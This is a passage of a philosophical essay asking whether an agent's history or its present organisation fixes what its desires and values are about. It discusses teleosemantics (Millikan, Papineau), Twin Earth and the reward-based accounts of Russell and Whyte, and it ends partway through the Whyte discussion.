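# Whether constitutive or historical explanation fixes what an agent's values are about

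## What makes a value about one thing rather than another

Wanting chocolate and caring about a daughter are mental states that are about something. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, and they call what a state is about its content. They disagree over what gives a state its content. On historical views, a value is about whatever explains how it arose, through natural selection, learning or causal contact with things. On constitutive views, a value's content depends on its current role in the agent's mind and on its relations to the agent's other attitudes and to the world.

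In this dispute, a value is a lasting state of caring about something, which guides an agent's choices, feelings and judgements. The word can also mean the goodness of the thing itself, but it is not used that way here. A desire is a simpler state that moves an agent to bring something about, and a preference ranks one option or outcome above another. A father who cares about his daughter will want her home by midnight, and he may prefer a cramped flat near her school to a house an hour away. Once she is home, his desire is satisfied, but he still cares about her. Definitions vary a little. In *Moral Responsibility*, for example, the philosopher Alfred Mele (2025) holds that someone values a thing, at least in a thin sense, only if she has a positive motivational attitude toward it and believes it is good.

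### Satisfaction conditions

Desires are the easiest place to begin, because one can often say exactly what would fulfil them. A desire has a satisfaction condition, the state of affairs that would fulfil it, just as a belief has a truth condition. The belief that the earth moves, for example, is true if and only if the earth moves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit, in that a belief is supposed to conform to the world, whereas the world is supposed to conform to a desire. *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh, 2023) defends the standard view that a desire that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p* obtains. Satisfaction in this sense doesn't depend on feelings. A novelist who wants readers to enjoy her book in a hundred years gets what she wanted if they do, though she will never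 know, and many people feel flat after getting what they wanted.

When a person says what she wants, she may leave out part of what would satisfy her desire. Farokhi Kakesh discusses Jamie, who says that he wants a Persian rug and in fact wants one for his living room. If he got a Persian rug made for hanging on a wall, he would have a Persian rug, but his desire would remain unfulfilled. So a theory of content has to explain what the desire is for, which may be more specific than the words that report it.

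Lasting care fits the scheme less neatly, because no single event fulfils a father's love for his daughter. But his love gives rise to desires that have satisfaction conditions, and those conditions settle much of what one would want to know about the love's object. For example, he might want her to be well, or he might want to stop worrying. A drug that removed his worry but left her ill would fulfil only the second desire.

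A desire's satisfaction condition is not simply whatever the desire brings about, because people want things that never happen. If a woman wants her brother to survive an operation and he dies, his survival is still what she wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives stranger examples, such as wanting pi to be a rational number or wanting never to have been born. (Some theorists would call these wishes and not desires, but the brother's case does not depend on that.) Desires also have effects that nobody wanted. When Nora makes tea because she wants some, she also heats the kitchen and leaves a ring on the table. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault and, out of nerves, becomes disposed to serve that way, though he does not want to double fault. If a desire were for whatever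 it produced, no desire could fail, because any result would count as getting what one wanted.

Actual causes don't settle what a value is about either. An advertisement or a missed lunch may cause a craving for chocolate, but the craving is for neither. The same problem is well known for beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If a belief represented whatever caused beliefs of its type, Joan's belief would have the content "there is a cat or a small fox", and it would be true. Every other apparently mistaken belief would be true for the same reason.

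Some of a state's causes and effects may still matter to its content, but it is hard to say which ones, and why, without already assuming what the state is about.

### Two senses of "because"

"What explains this desire's being for chocolate?" can mean two things, which Shamik Dasgupta (2017) separates in *Constitutive Explanation* using the example of a table. We can explain why there is a table here by saying that someone put it here yesterday, or by saying that there are pieces of wood arranged in the shape of a table. These answers do not compete, because the first gives the causal history and the second identifies what about the present situation makes it the case that there is a table. Dasgupta calls the second kind of answer a constitutive explanation, and he insists that it is an everyday notion that people outside philosophy recognise at once.

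A ten-pound note shows how constitutive and historical explanation can overlap. Its owner got it from a cash machine on Tuesday, which explains how it came to be in her wallet but not what makes it a ten-pound note. It would be worth the same if she had found it in the street. It is a ten-pound note, roughly, because the Bank of England issued it at that value and has not withdrawn it. But issuing is a past event, so the constitutive explanation includes some of the note's history. A copy that matched the note fibre for fibre would still be a forgery, because it came from the wrong press.

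Historical and constitutive explanations usually answer different questions, so for most purposes they don't conflict. Everyone can agree that natural selection helps to explain why parents love their children. The dispute begins when someone claims that a value's past is part of what makes it about one thing rather than another. Opponents of this view can accept every fact about evolution and childhood, but they hold that these facts explain only how the agent came to have the value, just as a cash machine explains only how someone came to have a banknote. Historical theorists think that at least some of these facts are more like the note's having been issued by the Bank, which is part of what makes it a banknote.

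### The sufficiency claim and the dependence claim

History could play a stronger or a weaker role in making an agent's values about one thing rather than another. The *sufficiency claim* is that facts about causal origin fix what the agent's values are about, without facts about its present organisation. The *dependence claim* is that two agents alike in present organisation and surroundings can have values about different things because their pasts differ, where "because" is meant constitutively.

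Banknotes satisfy the analogue of the dependence claim, as the forgery shows, but not that of the sufficiency claim. The ash of a genuine ten-pound note has the right issuing history but is not a ten-pound note. History may therefore be necessary without being sufficient. The sufficiency claim, however, implies the dependence claim, given the modest assumption that pasts which fix different contents can sometimes lead to the same present organisation in the same surroundings.

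The difference between the dependence claim and the sufficiency claim matters for judging historical theories fairly. Teleological theories derive content from biological or learned functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on these theories, their proponents hold that content depends "at least in part" on such functions. They also tend to accept that two physical replicas can differ in what their mental states refer to. That commits them to something close to the dependence claim. Someone who argues that parental love is really about copying genes, only because copying genes explains why it evolved, needs something much nearer to the sufficiency claim.

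The sufficiency claim becomes trivial unless "origin" is defined carefully. If an agent's origin is everything that has happened up to and including this moment, it includes the agent's present organisation. Even a philosopher who thinks that present organisation alone fixes content would then have to agree that origin fixes it. Ending the history one second earlier does not help much, because if the laws of nature are deterministic, those laws and the state of the world a second ago together entail the present organisation. But entailment is a poor guide to explanation. Dasgupta makes a related point about human origins. Under deterministic laws that work equally well in both directions of time, the present follows from the future as much as from the past, yet no one concludes that the future explains how humans came to exist.

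The origin of a value therefore has to mean the past causes that produced or preserved it, described without mentioning the organisation they resulted in. It can include the effects that earlier states of the same kind had, which of those effects led to the states being kept, and which things the agent encountered. Present organisation, in turn, has to be described without mentioning its history. Mele, writing about moral responsibility, defines an agent's internal condition in this way, as what all the psychological truths about him specify, so long as they are "silent on how he came to be" as he is. This approach is right but needs one change, because the psychological truths about a person normally include what he wants, so two agents in the same internal condition would have to want the same things. To test the dependence claim, present organisation has to consist of causal relations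 among the agent's states and behaviour, described without mentioning content.

With origin and organisation apart, each claim has a test.

| What stays the same | What varies | Claim under test | Result that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Present organisation | Sufficiency | A difference in content refutes it |
| Present organisation and surroundings | Origin | Dependence | A difference in content, owed to the past, establishes it |

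To test the sufficiency claim, suppose that two sisters were each given chocolate by their grandmother every Sunday. One now buys chocolate wherever she can and skips the visits. The other visits every Sunday, whether or not there is chocolate, and never eats it at home. It's natural to say that the first came to want chocolate and the second came to want the visits. If the two desires have the same origin, that origin did not fix what they are about. A defender may well be right to reply that the origins differed, since one girl was attending to the taste and the other to the company. But each such repair adds facts about how the girls' minds worked at the time. If the defender continues until the description of the past includes the mental organisation each girl ended up with, the claim is trivial again.

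We can test the dependence claim by imagining two women in the same town who now have identical tendencies to seek chocolate, enjoy it and reason about how to get some. One acquired the taste over thirty years, and a surgeon gave it to the other last night. Whether they want the same thing is harder to judge than the case of the sisters, because the two women will behave in exactly the same way. Donald Davidson's Swampman, a duplicate of a living man that forms by chance, is the extreme version, since the duplicate has no past at all.

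### Twin Earth

The best-known argument that two agents can be alike internally but differ in what their words or thoughts are about comes from Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam imagines a planet very like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is a compound he abbreviates as XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. People there speak English and call it "water".

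Putnam then sets the case in 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. Even so, Putnam argues, Oscar₁'s word "water" applies to H₂O and Oscar₂'s applies to XYZ. His reason is that a speaker who points to a glass and says "this is water" presupposes that the liquid in it is the same liquid as most of what he and his community have called "water" on other occasions. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a question for chemistry, and it may be one that no one alive can answer. Putnam also gives a real-life example. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two trees were exactly alike, yet his word "elm" applied to elms.

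Putnam's argument is about words, but philosophers have extended it to attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* (2002) defines *externalism* as the view that having certain mental states with content requires standing in the right relations to one's environment. Internalists hold that such states depend only on the agent's intrinsic properties. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, externalists mean that the dependence on outside things is constitutive, so their view is about what makes a thought's content what it is, as well as how people come to have their thoughts.

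With desires, the argument is persuasive in some versions and weak in others. Suppose a man who cannot tell elms from beeches orders an elm for his garden and the nursery delivers a beech. He may be delighted, but he did not get what he wanted. The example of Oscar₁ is less clear. He wants a drink, XYZ would quench his thirst, and it's not obvious that drinking it would leave any of his desires unfulfilled. Some critics of Putnam also hold that in 1750 "water" covered any liquid sufficiently like water. If they are right, the two Oscars' desires may have had the same content.

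Accepting Putnam's verdict does not commit someone to the dependence claim. Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ live among different liquids and also grew up among them, so the story varies present surroundings and past together. Putnam's phrase about "other occasions" brings in earlier uses of the word, but a philosopher could hold that the present lakes and the present community alone determine what the word refers to. To isolate the past, suppose that Oscar₁ is moved to Twin Earth in his sleep, wakes among XYZ and asks for water. If he is asking for H₂O, and Oscar₂ in the next room is asking for XYZ, then two agents in the same surroundings want different things because of where they have been. Many people accept that verdict about his first morning there but become less confident of it when they imagine him staying for years. This gives the dependence claim some support, but it also suggests that present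 surroundings can in time outweigh the past.

### Content, ownership and justification

Arguments about where values come from often conflate questions of content, ownership and justification. Someone who learns that natural selection favoured parental love may conclude that the love is really for something other than the child (content), that it isn't truly the parent's own (ownership), or that there is no good reason for it (justification). An argument for one of these conclusions is not by itself an argument for the others.

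There is a separate, large literature on what makes a desire a person's own. Harry Frankfurt holds that this depends on the structure of the person's mind. If he is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it is well integrated with the rest of his mind, then for his moral responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way", as Mele quotes him. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, objects that a manipulator could produce a perfectly integrated set of desires, or even a whole coherent life. On Christman's own historical account, as Mele (1993) reports it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational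 and free of self-deception.

Mele also thinks that history matters, but he requires less of it. His favourite cases are ones in which an agent's values are reversed. In one, a woman who worked hard to become exceptionally kind wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer, which manipulators gave her overnight without her consent. Mele is readily drawn to the verdict that she is not morally responsible for acting on those values the next morning. He draws a negative requirement from such cases, that an agent must lack a history of this kind, but he does not require that she have any past as an agent.

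Mele also calls his position externalism, but it addresses a different question from Putnam's, as the reversal case shows. The case works only if the woman now has a killer's values, with a killer's aims as their objects. If her strange past had changed what those values were about, she would have no murderous desire to be excused for. History can therefore affect whether a value is her own without affecting what it is about.

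Whether a value is justified is also a separate question from what it is about. In evolutionary debunking arguments, for instance, the origin of moral beliefs is a reason to doubt them. But a father may have every reason to care about his daughter, whether his caring came from natural selection, years of bedtime stories or both. He may also have a desire that is clearly for revenge and that he would be better off without. To ask whether either attitude is justified, one needs at least a rough idea of its object, and historical and constitutive views disagree about what gives it that object.

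## The historical view: a desire is for what it was selected to produce

When Nora acts on her desire for tea, she also heats her kitchen and leaves a ring on the table. A theory of content has to explain why her desire is only for the tea. Teleological theories of content, or *teleosemantics*, explain this by the desire's history. Nora still forms the desire because it got her tea on earlier occasions, and the rings on the table played no part in its persistence. On this view, that history makes it a desire for tea.

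### Selected functions

Biologists already separate effects in this way. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defends the view that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. On her definition, an item's function is to do what earlier items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the item. (Inclusive fitness is, roughly, success in passing on genes, including the copies that relatives carry.) If the sound of one animal's heart once startled a predator, the noise contributed to that animal's fitness, but it still isn't the heart's function, because it did not cause selection to favour the genes for hearts.

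A trait can lose a function it once had. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that selection favoured for flight, but flippers are not for flying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "modern history" versions of the theory, which account for such cases by basing a trait's function on recent selection.

Neander's definition covers physiology, but most human desires, such as wanting a Persian rug, are far too recent for natural selection to have favoured them individually. Teleosemantic theories therefore count other selection processes too, and some appeal to learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Justin Garson argues that keeping some items and losing others is a kind of selection even without copying, so changes among the connections in a single brain would count. In this broad sense, a *selected function* is the effect that led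 natural selection or learning to preserve a trait.

Robert Cummins gave a rival account of function that makes no reference to the past. On his view, as Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford describe it in *Millikan and Her Critics* (2013), a mechanism's function is anything it does that contributes to the capacities of a larger system, and the investigator's interests decide which capacity matters. For a physiologist studying circulation, the heart's function is to pump. In an example from Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), clouds have the function of making rain for someone studying the water cycle, although clouds have no purpose. For someone asking how a kitchen stays warm, Nora's kettle has the function of heating the room.

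Cummins's account has trouble with things that don't work. Under his definition, something has the function of pumping only if it can pump. A heart too diseased to pump therefore lacks that function, and it is hard to say in what sense the heart is failing. Under Neander's definition it still has the function, because pumping is what earlier hearts did. A defender of Cummins could answer that the diseased heart belongs to a type whose typical members pump. Millikan objects that typical members may fail too, since most mating displays might attract no mate and still be mating displays. Resembling things that work is not enough either, since driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one.

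Another defence appeals to what a thing would do under normal conditions. Millikan asks what makes conditions normal, using the example of a mouse called Amos. If normal conditions are the average conditions for mice, then sending every other mouse into outer space would change Amos's normal dispositions, and his main one would be to explode. If they are the conditions in which he would do best, they include a world without cats. She concludes that an account of normal conditions has to mention something like the conditions in which the dispositions of mice actually helped mice to survive, and those are a matter of history.

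Some philosophers accept these results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some supporters of Cummins's approach deny that biology needs a notion of malfunction, while others treat abnormal functioning as statistically unusual functioning. But Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that physiologists need a notion of normal or proper function even to explain how bodies and brains operate, and that Cummins's original notion does not supply it.

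A desire can go unfulfilled without anything being wrong with it, but a theory of desire still needs the same distinction between what a thing is for and what it does. A thirsty man in a locked cell wants water even though his desire cannot get him any. Selected functions allow for this because they depend on what such desires did in the past. However, a constitutive theory of desire does not have to use Cummins's notion of function, so the case against Cummins is not a case against constitutive theories in general.

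### Papineau's account of desire

David Papineau's *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his book *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), starts from functionalism, the view that beliefs and desires are internal states that causally mediate between perception and behaviour. Papineau thinks functionalism describes how these states cause an agent to act but not what they are about. Adding a desire's distant effects to the description would not be enough, because those effects include unintended consequences as well as the desire's object.

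He proposes that a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that the desire has the biological purpose of producing. On his historical definition, a thing's purpose is to do B just in case the thing is now present because some past selection process favoured things that do B. Strictly, selection favours the ability to form desires of a given type. The process may be natural selection or an individual's own learning, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar for food.

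Unlike a desire, a belief has no result of its own. The belief that there is water in the kettle can help someone to make tea or to put out a fire. Papineau explains this by how each kind of state helps an agent to act well. Desires vary because different results suit an agent at different times, and beliefs vary because the same result calls for different means in different circumstances. A belief's standard purpose is to help produce whatever result the desires acting alongside it are for, and its truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy those desires. If Nora wants tea and opens the blue tin because she believes it contains tea, opening it will get her what she wants only if it does contain tea, which is also the condition for her belief to be true.

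The explanation therefore starts with desire. History determines what a desire is for, and one can then work out what a belief is about from how it helps satisfy desires. Papineau adds that in other respects the two depend on each other. A desire cannot fulfill its function without beliefs to guide action, and he expects beliefs and desires to become distinct from each other as a mind develops.

Putting desire first helps Papineau with a standard objection. Suppose natural selection has disposed people to believe, before unavoidable violence, that they won't get hurt, because people who believe this don't flinch. The belief would then seem to serve its biological purpose even when it is false. Papineau imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unscratched than win the battle. Someone persuades Cuthbert that he is safe, so he fights and gets hurt. His belief has served the special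 purpose of making him fight, but not the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to help satisfy the agent's desires. To do that, it would have had to be true. Cuthbert's desire is also clearly for his own safety, even though pursuing it on this occasion would do him no biological good.

### One equation with two unknowns

Actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires that they aim at. Although this principle connects beliefs, desires and success without appealing to history or selection, it cannot explain content by itself. It helps to fix what an agent believes given what she wants, and vice versa, but a theory of content cannot take either for granted. Papineau compares the task to solving "a single equation with two unknowns".

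To see the problem, suppose a woman is standing in front of two unmarked taps. The left tap gives tea and the right tap gives coffee. She wants tea, believes that the left tap gives tea and the right tap coffee, and turns the left tap. If we swap tea and coffee throughout our description of her beliefs and desires, she wants coffee, believes that the left tap gives coffee and the right tap tea, and turns the left tap. Her action is exactly as rational on this description as on the first.

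The principle about true beliefs cannot rule out the swapped description. Applied to this case, it requires only the following:

*If the left tap gives X, then turning the left tap gets her X.*

This holds whether X is tea, coffee or engine oil, and whatever comes out of the tap. When tea comes out, the usual description counts her belief as true and her desire as satisfied, while the swapped description counts the belief as false and the desire as frustrated. Both descriptions conform to the principle because it covers only actions based on true beliefs. Considering more of her beliefs will not rule out the swapped description, provided that the swap is applied to all of them. For example, if she thinks that tea is made from leaves, then under the swapped description she thinks that coffee is. Papineau argues more generally that any permutation of what names and predicates refer to will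 fit the principle, as long as it is applied in the same way to beliefs and desires.

The swapped description may still seem absurd, since the woman can see and smell the tea, calls it "tea", and drinks it with obvious pleasure. These are good reasons to reject the description, but they concern what causes her beliefs and what pleases her, which the principle doesn't cover. So the argument shows that a theory of content needs something more than the link between true beliefs and satisfied desires, without settling what that should be.

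Papineau adds that selection fixes what a desire is for. If the woman's desire persists because earlier desires of its type got her tea, it is a desire for tea. The principle then gives the content of her belief. Turning the left tap will satisfy the desire only if that tap gives tea, so she believes that it does. Most actions rest on several beliefs, and for these Papineau imagines solving a set of simultaneous equations, in which each belief's truth condition has to guarantee success if the other relevant beliefs are true.

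Papineau considers two other things one might add. A desire might be for whatever makes it go away, or for whatever result makes the agent more likely to repeat the action that led to it. Salted peanuts are a problem for the first idea, because eating a few makes people want more. Sour grapes are another, since people sometimes stop wanting what they fail to get. Papineau's own experience is a problem for the second idea, because he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop but has not come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. These examples count against the simplest versions of each idea, though a more careful account of learning might avoid them.

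Papineau also gives a positive argument for selection. People who want ice cream and have true beliefs tend to get ice cream. The brain states involved presumably differ from person to person, and the relevant beliefs differ too. One person truly believes that the shop is open, while another truly believes that there is ice cream within reach. He argues that it would be incredible for such varied arrangements to keep producing the same result unless a selection process had favoured them for producing it.

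This is a good reason to expect that people usually want what their desires were selected to produce. It is a weaker reason to think that selection is what makes a desire a desire for ice cream. Someone who holds a constitutive view can agree that evolution and learning explain why people have states that reliably lead them to ice cream, and still maintain that the present role of those states makes them desires for it. Papineau further claims that having a certain content consists in having a certain selected effect, much as being water consists in being H₂O. He presents this as a theoretical reduction, which can be true even though nobody thinks of natural selection when ascribing desires, and which may overturn some everyday judgements.

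In other cases the theory would settle what everyday judgement leaves open. Papineau describes a woman with a recurring desire that takes her to a certain spot in a park. She isn't sure whether she goes for the flowers or the restful atmosphere, and perhaps nothing in everyday psychology settles the matter. He thinks there is still a fact about which earlier effect of the desire has preserved it, and that this effect is what she wants. An opponent would accept the fact about her past but describe it as the reason she keeps going. The opponent would add that if her present psychology favours neither object, she has no definite desire for either.

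### Producers, consumers and Normal conditions

Millikan's version of teleosemantics also distinguishes the *producer* of a representation, the mechanism that makes it, from its *consumer*, the mechanism that uses it. Ryder and colleagues illustrate this with beavers, which slap their tails to signal danger. The slapping beaver is the producer, and the beavers that hear the slap and flee are the consumers. The consumers' function is to escape danger, and fleeing at the sound served that function in the past because there was some danger to escape. Danger is therefore a *Normal condition*, one that has to appear in an explanation of how the slap did its job in the past. Millikan capitalizes "Normal" to mark this historical sense. A Normal condition may be rare. Even if most slaps were false alarms, danger would still be the condition under which fleeing had helped beavers escape.

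Fleeing beavers also need oxygen, so oxygen is a Normal condition too, and Millikan has to explain why a slap does not mean that oxygen is present. She uses a *mapping rule*. The time and place of a slap vary with the time and place of danger, not with oxygen. Bee dances show this more clearly, because each variation corresponds to a different location of nectar relative to the hive and the sun. A dance gets its content from the rule that must hold for the watching bees to reach nectar the way their ancestors did.

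A desire gets its content from an effect rather than a condition. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) classifies desires as *directive* representations, comparable to blueprints. Their function is to guide the mechanisms that use them in bringing about their satisfaction conditions. On her account, the function of the systems that make and use desires is to form desires whose fulfilment would benefit the agent and then, if circumstances allow, to act to fulfil them.

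Millikan suggests that most desires may never be satisfied. Some, such as the desire to square the circle, may be impossible to satisfy, and the mechanisms that normally help to fulfil desires cannot make it rain tomorrow. What a desire is for depends on how desires led to fulfilment on the occasions that explain why the system survived. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, makes a similar point about sperm, which are for fertilising eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

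The division into producers and consumers also blocks a regress. If a map has meaning only because its readers have thoughts about it, something must give those thoughts their meaning, and it cannot always be further thoughts. In Papineau's account, the consumer interprets a state by acting appropriately, so nothing in the mechanism has to form another thought or understand the representation first.

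### Desires that nobody has had before

People can want things that nobody has wanted before. Millikan's example is a desire to climb Mount Everest backward. No earlier desire of that kind existed, so selection cannot have favoured it for its effects. She deals with this by allowing what a mechanism produces to get its function from the mechanism.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* gives a rough definition with two parts. An item has a *direct* function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed the function, and it exists because they did. It has a *derived* function if it was produced by a device that has the function and that, in such circumstances, normally performs it by producing an item like this one.

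Millikan explains derived functions with the example of a chameleon. Its pigment-changing mechanism has the function of making the skin match whatever surface the animal is on, which hides it from predators. On a surface new to chameleons, the mechanism may produce a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because that is what the mechanism is for. If the mechanism goes wrong and turns the animal orange on grey rock, the orange skin has the same function but fails to perform it.

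A new mental state can get its content in a similar way. Ryder and colleagues describe how this might work in motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Selection favoured a systematic correspondence between states of the cortex and positions of the limbs, so a new state can have the function of producing a position that no ancestor adopted. The desire to climb Everest backward would need a much more elaborate correspondence between inner states and outcomes in the wider world.

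It is less clear what fixes that correspondence. Many rules fit every past success but give different results in new cases, which derived functions were meant to handle. Ryder and colleagues report that the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who broadly accepts Millikan's approach, thinks a one-to-one mapping between representations and the world is too weak a relation for her purposes. Still, a historical theory needs something like derived functions, because without them it could explain hunger and thirst but not the ambitions that take up much of a human life.

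### Optimisation

Some defenders of teleosemantics generalise the view to say that a symbol is about whatever some process has optimised it to match. This explains why a map of Paris is about Paris but Paris is not about the map, even though each carries information about the other. The mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the city, not the other way round. Natural selection and learning can also do this adjusting, so the explanation does not have to assume a mind whose thoughts already have content.

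Desires complicate this picture because an agent who acts on a desire changes the world. Nora, for example, changes her kitchen until there is tea in it. "Optimisation" could therefore refer to the past process that shaped her desire or to her present steering towards tea. If her present steering is what makes the desire a desire for tea, its content depends on present organisation, and the theory is constitutive. A historical theory has to say that the relevant optimisation took place in the past and shaped the desire according to what it would bring about.

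### Frustrated desires and unintended effects

Frustrated desires are easy to describe on the historical view. The woman whose brother died in surgery had a desire whose function was to bring about his survival, and it did not perform that function. A thing can have a function without being able to perform it. Millikan points out that a broken can opener is still for opening cans. So the woman's desire had its function even if nothing she could have done would have saved her brother, though speaking of a function is a little strained in that case.

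The historical view can also rule out most unintended effects as objects of desire, because they play no part in preserving the desires that cause them. Even if making tea always heats Nora's kitchen, the heating is a side effect of her desire as long as the warmth has not helped to keep her making tea. On this view, Stampe's nervous tennis player does not want to double fault either, because double faults are not what led selection or learning to preserve states like the player's.

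Even a very good result of a trait or a desire may be an accident. Papineau imagines an insect whose camouflage delights a child, and the child's laughter scares off a hungry bird. The camouflage saved the insect, but not by hiding it, which is its specific function. Similarly, someone may go out for milk and meet the person she later marries. Her desire was for milk, even though the meeting came to matter much more to her.

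### What teleosemantics claims about history

Millikan sometimes comes close to the sufficiency claim. In 1989 she wrote that the right kind of history is "sufficient to set the norms that determine purposiveness", and that present dispositions are not necessary. But she was writing about purposes, which are not the same as content. Millikan (2014), in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, observes that a stomach has the purpose of digesting food but is not about anything. A purpose gives rise to aboutness only when it is explicitly represented, which requires a system of contrasting possible representations, a mapping from these to possible results, and mechanisms that cooperate in using them.

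These requirements also involve history, since selection or some kind of tuning must have fitted the mechanisms to one another. But which of the possible representations an agent has now is a fact about the present. On Monday a climber may want to climb Everest backward, and on Tuesday she may want soup, with the same history of selection behind both desires. That history helps determine what each desire is for, but not which one she has. Papineau also relies on the present when he explains why a desire for chocolate is not a desire to pass on genes. He appeals to what the desire would make a person pursue whether or not she thought it a means to something else.

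Neither philosopher, then, holds that an agent's origins fix her desires regardless of her present organisation. Both accept the dependence claim, even for a duplicate that forms by chance, whose states would have no content of this kind. For a less exotic test, suppose that Papineau's woman in the park has a counterpart who visits the same spot. The two are now alike in all their tendencies to think, feel and act, but the flowers have kept the first woman's desire going and the quiet has kept the second's going. On Papineau's theory, they want different things. If the council dug up the flower beds overnight, only the first woman would have a desire that her next visit could not satisfy, although both would react to the bare earth in the same way.

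## Reward accounts: from past learning to present capacity to learn

Papineau counts learning among the selection processes that can give a desire its object. A theory could leave out evolution and appeal only to what rewards an agent within her own life. In the versions that philosophers have worked out, past rewards play a smaller part than one would expect, and in some they play no part in fixing what a desire is for. Such a theory looks historical nonetheless, because an agent learns from a reward only after it has arrived.

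### What brings a desire to rest

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell uses the example of a hungry animal to explain desire. The animal is restless, goes to places where it often finds food, sniffs about, eats as soon as it can, and then perhaps lies down and sleeps. Russell calls such a series of movements a *behaviour-cycle*. The cycle tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, accident or another cycle interrupts it. Its purpose is the result that ends it, normally by bringing a period of quiet, and the animal desires that result while the cycle lasts.

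The animal doesn't have to think of food. A bird building its first nest can't foresee the chicks it will feed, so Russell concludes that an impulse pushes it into each act. In people the push comes from discomfort, which he defines by its effect of stimulating movements that tend to end it. People also form beliefs about what will bring relief, and these may be wrong. Russell describes a man who wants revenge on the lover who jilted him but thinks himself too civilised for it, so he decides that he wants to go round the world. Travel disappoints him until he hears that someone has jilted her too, and he suddenly starts to enjoy the tropical islands.

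Russell's definition refers to what tends to end a cycle, not to what ended earlier ones. A chick that had never eaten could want food, as long as food would end its current cycle. The theory ties content to a present tendency, so it does not imply the dependence claim.

Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to Russell's definition with the case of a man who wants an apple and loses his appetite when someone punches him in the stomach. If a desire is for whatever ends it, the man wanted the punch. Peter Baumann (2020), in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, considers how Russell could reply. Russell might call the punch an accident that interrupted the cycle. But we can't tell an interruption from a completion unless we already know what would complete the cycle, which the definition was supposed to settle. A better repair is to require that the relief come from behaviour the discomfort caused.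 The man did not bring on the punch by looking for an apple, so the punch would not count as what he wanted.

This repair fails in gentler cases. Wittgenstein points out that someone who wishes for an apple may be satisfied by a pear. He may have found the pear while looking for an apple, and he may enjoy it more, but he still didn't get what he wished for. He may also eat the apple and stay hungry. Wittgenstein held that the relation between a wish and what would fulfil it is not a causal one that people discover by trying things out. Baumann thinks this point leaves Russell's account beyond repair. It is less decisive against a theoretical reduction like Papineau's, which need not match the way people talk. But Russell's account still fails to distinguish what someone wished for from what happens to satisfy him, as any causal theory must.

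The gap is wider when the agent can't live to see her desire fulfilled. Suppose a novelist wants to be remembered after her death. Believing that she will be remembered can relieve her discomfort, but being remembered can't, because she will be dead. Russell partly accepts this. He lists the wish that our work should be "the wonder of the age" among the wishes too large for our own efforts, and observes that believing such things gives people much of the satisfaction that their truth would give. He treats the desire for the belief as secondary, and says that satisfying it never wholly removes the original discomfort. But his definition gives the original desire no object except whatever would remove that discomfort. If a friend falsely tells the dying novelist that a great library has taken her manuscripts, she may die perfectly content. On Russell's definition, she got what she wanted, even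 if the manuscripts were thrown away.

### Adding reinforcement

Jamie Whyte's *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991) adds a condition that excludes the punch. The punch ends the man's desire, but it won't make him more inclined to repeat what he was doing the next time he wants an apple. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs Whyte's proposal roughly as follows. An outcome *G* is what a desire *D* is for if and only if:

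1. *D* causes some action *A*, *A* causes *G*, and *G* makes *D* cease; and
2. *D*'s ceasing makes it more probable that *D* will cause *A* in future.

If a woman wants chocolate and finds some in the fridge, getting it ends her desire and makes her more likely to go to the fridge next time. Drinking sour milk might also end a desire for food, but it wouldn't make her more likely to drink it again.

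Papineau's example of going to the corner shop is not a problem for this version, which requires only that he be more inclined to go there the next time he wants chocolate. His example of salted peanuts is still a problem, because eating a few doesn't end the desire for them.

Whyte himself noticed other difficulties. If someone slips cherries into a woman's handbag, she has the cherries she wanted, but she doesn't become more likely to repeat anything she did. If she wants real cherries and eats imitations she can't tell apart from them, her desire ceases and she goes back to the same stall, although she never got what she wanted. He answers that the two conditions need to hold only in normal circumstances. He can't define these as the circumstances in which desires cease when and only when they are fulfilled, because that would be circular, or as the usual circumstances, because mistakes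 might be usual.

At this point Millikan would appeal to history. Whyte instead asks what would still end the woman's desire and reinforce her behaviour no matter how much her perception improved. Imitation cherries would not, since she would notice the difference. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objects that one can't say which changes to her perception would be improvements without assuming what she wants. Whyte could reply that he means only a greater ability to tell things apart. But that ability might change the desire itself, since a woman who could taste tiny differences in acidity might stop wanting most cherries.

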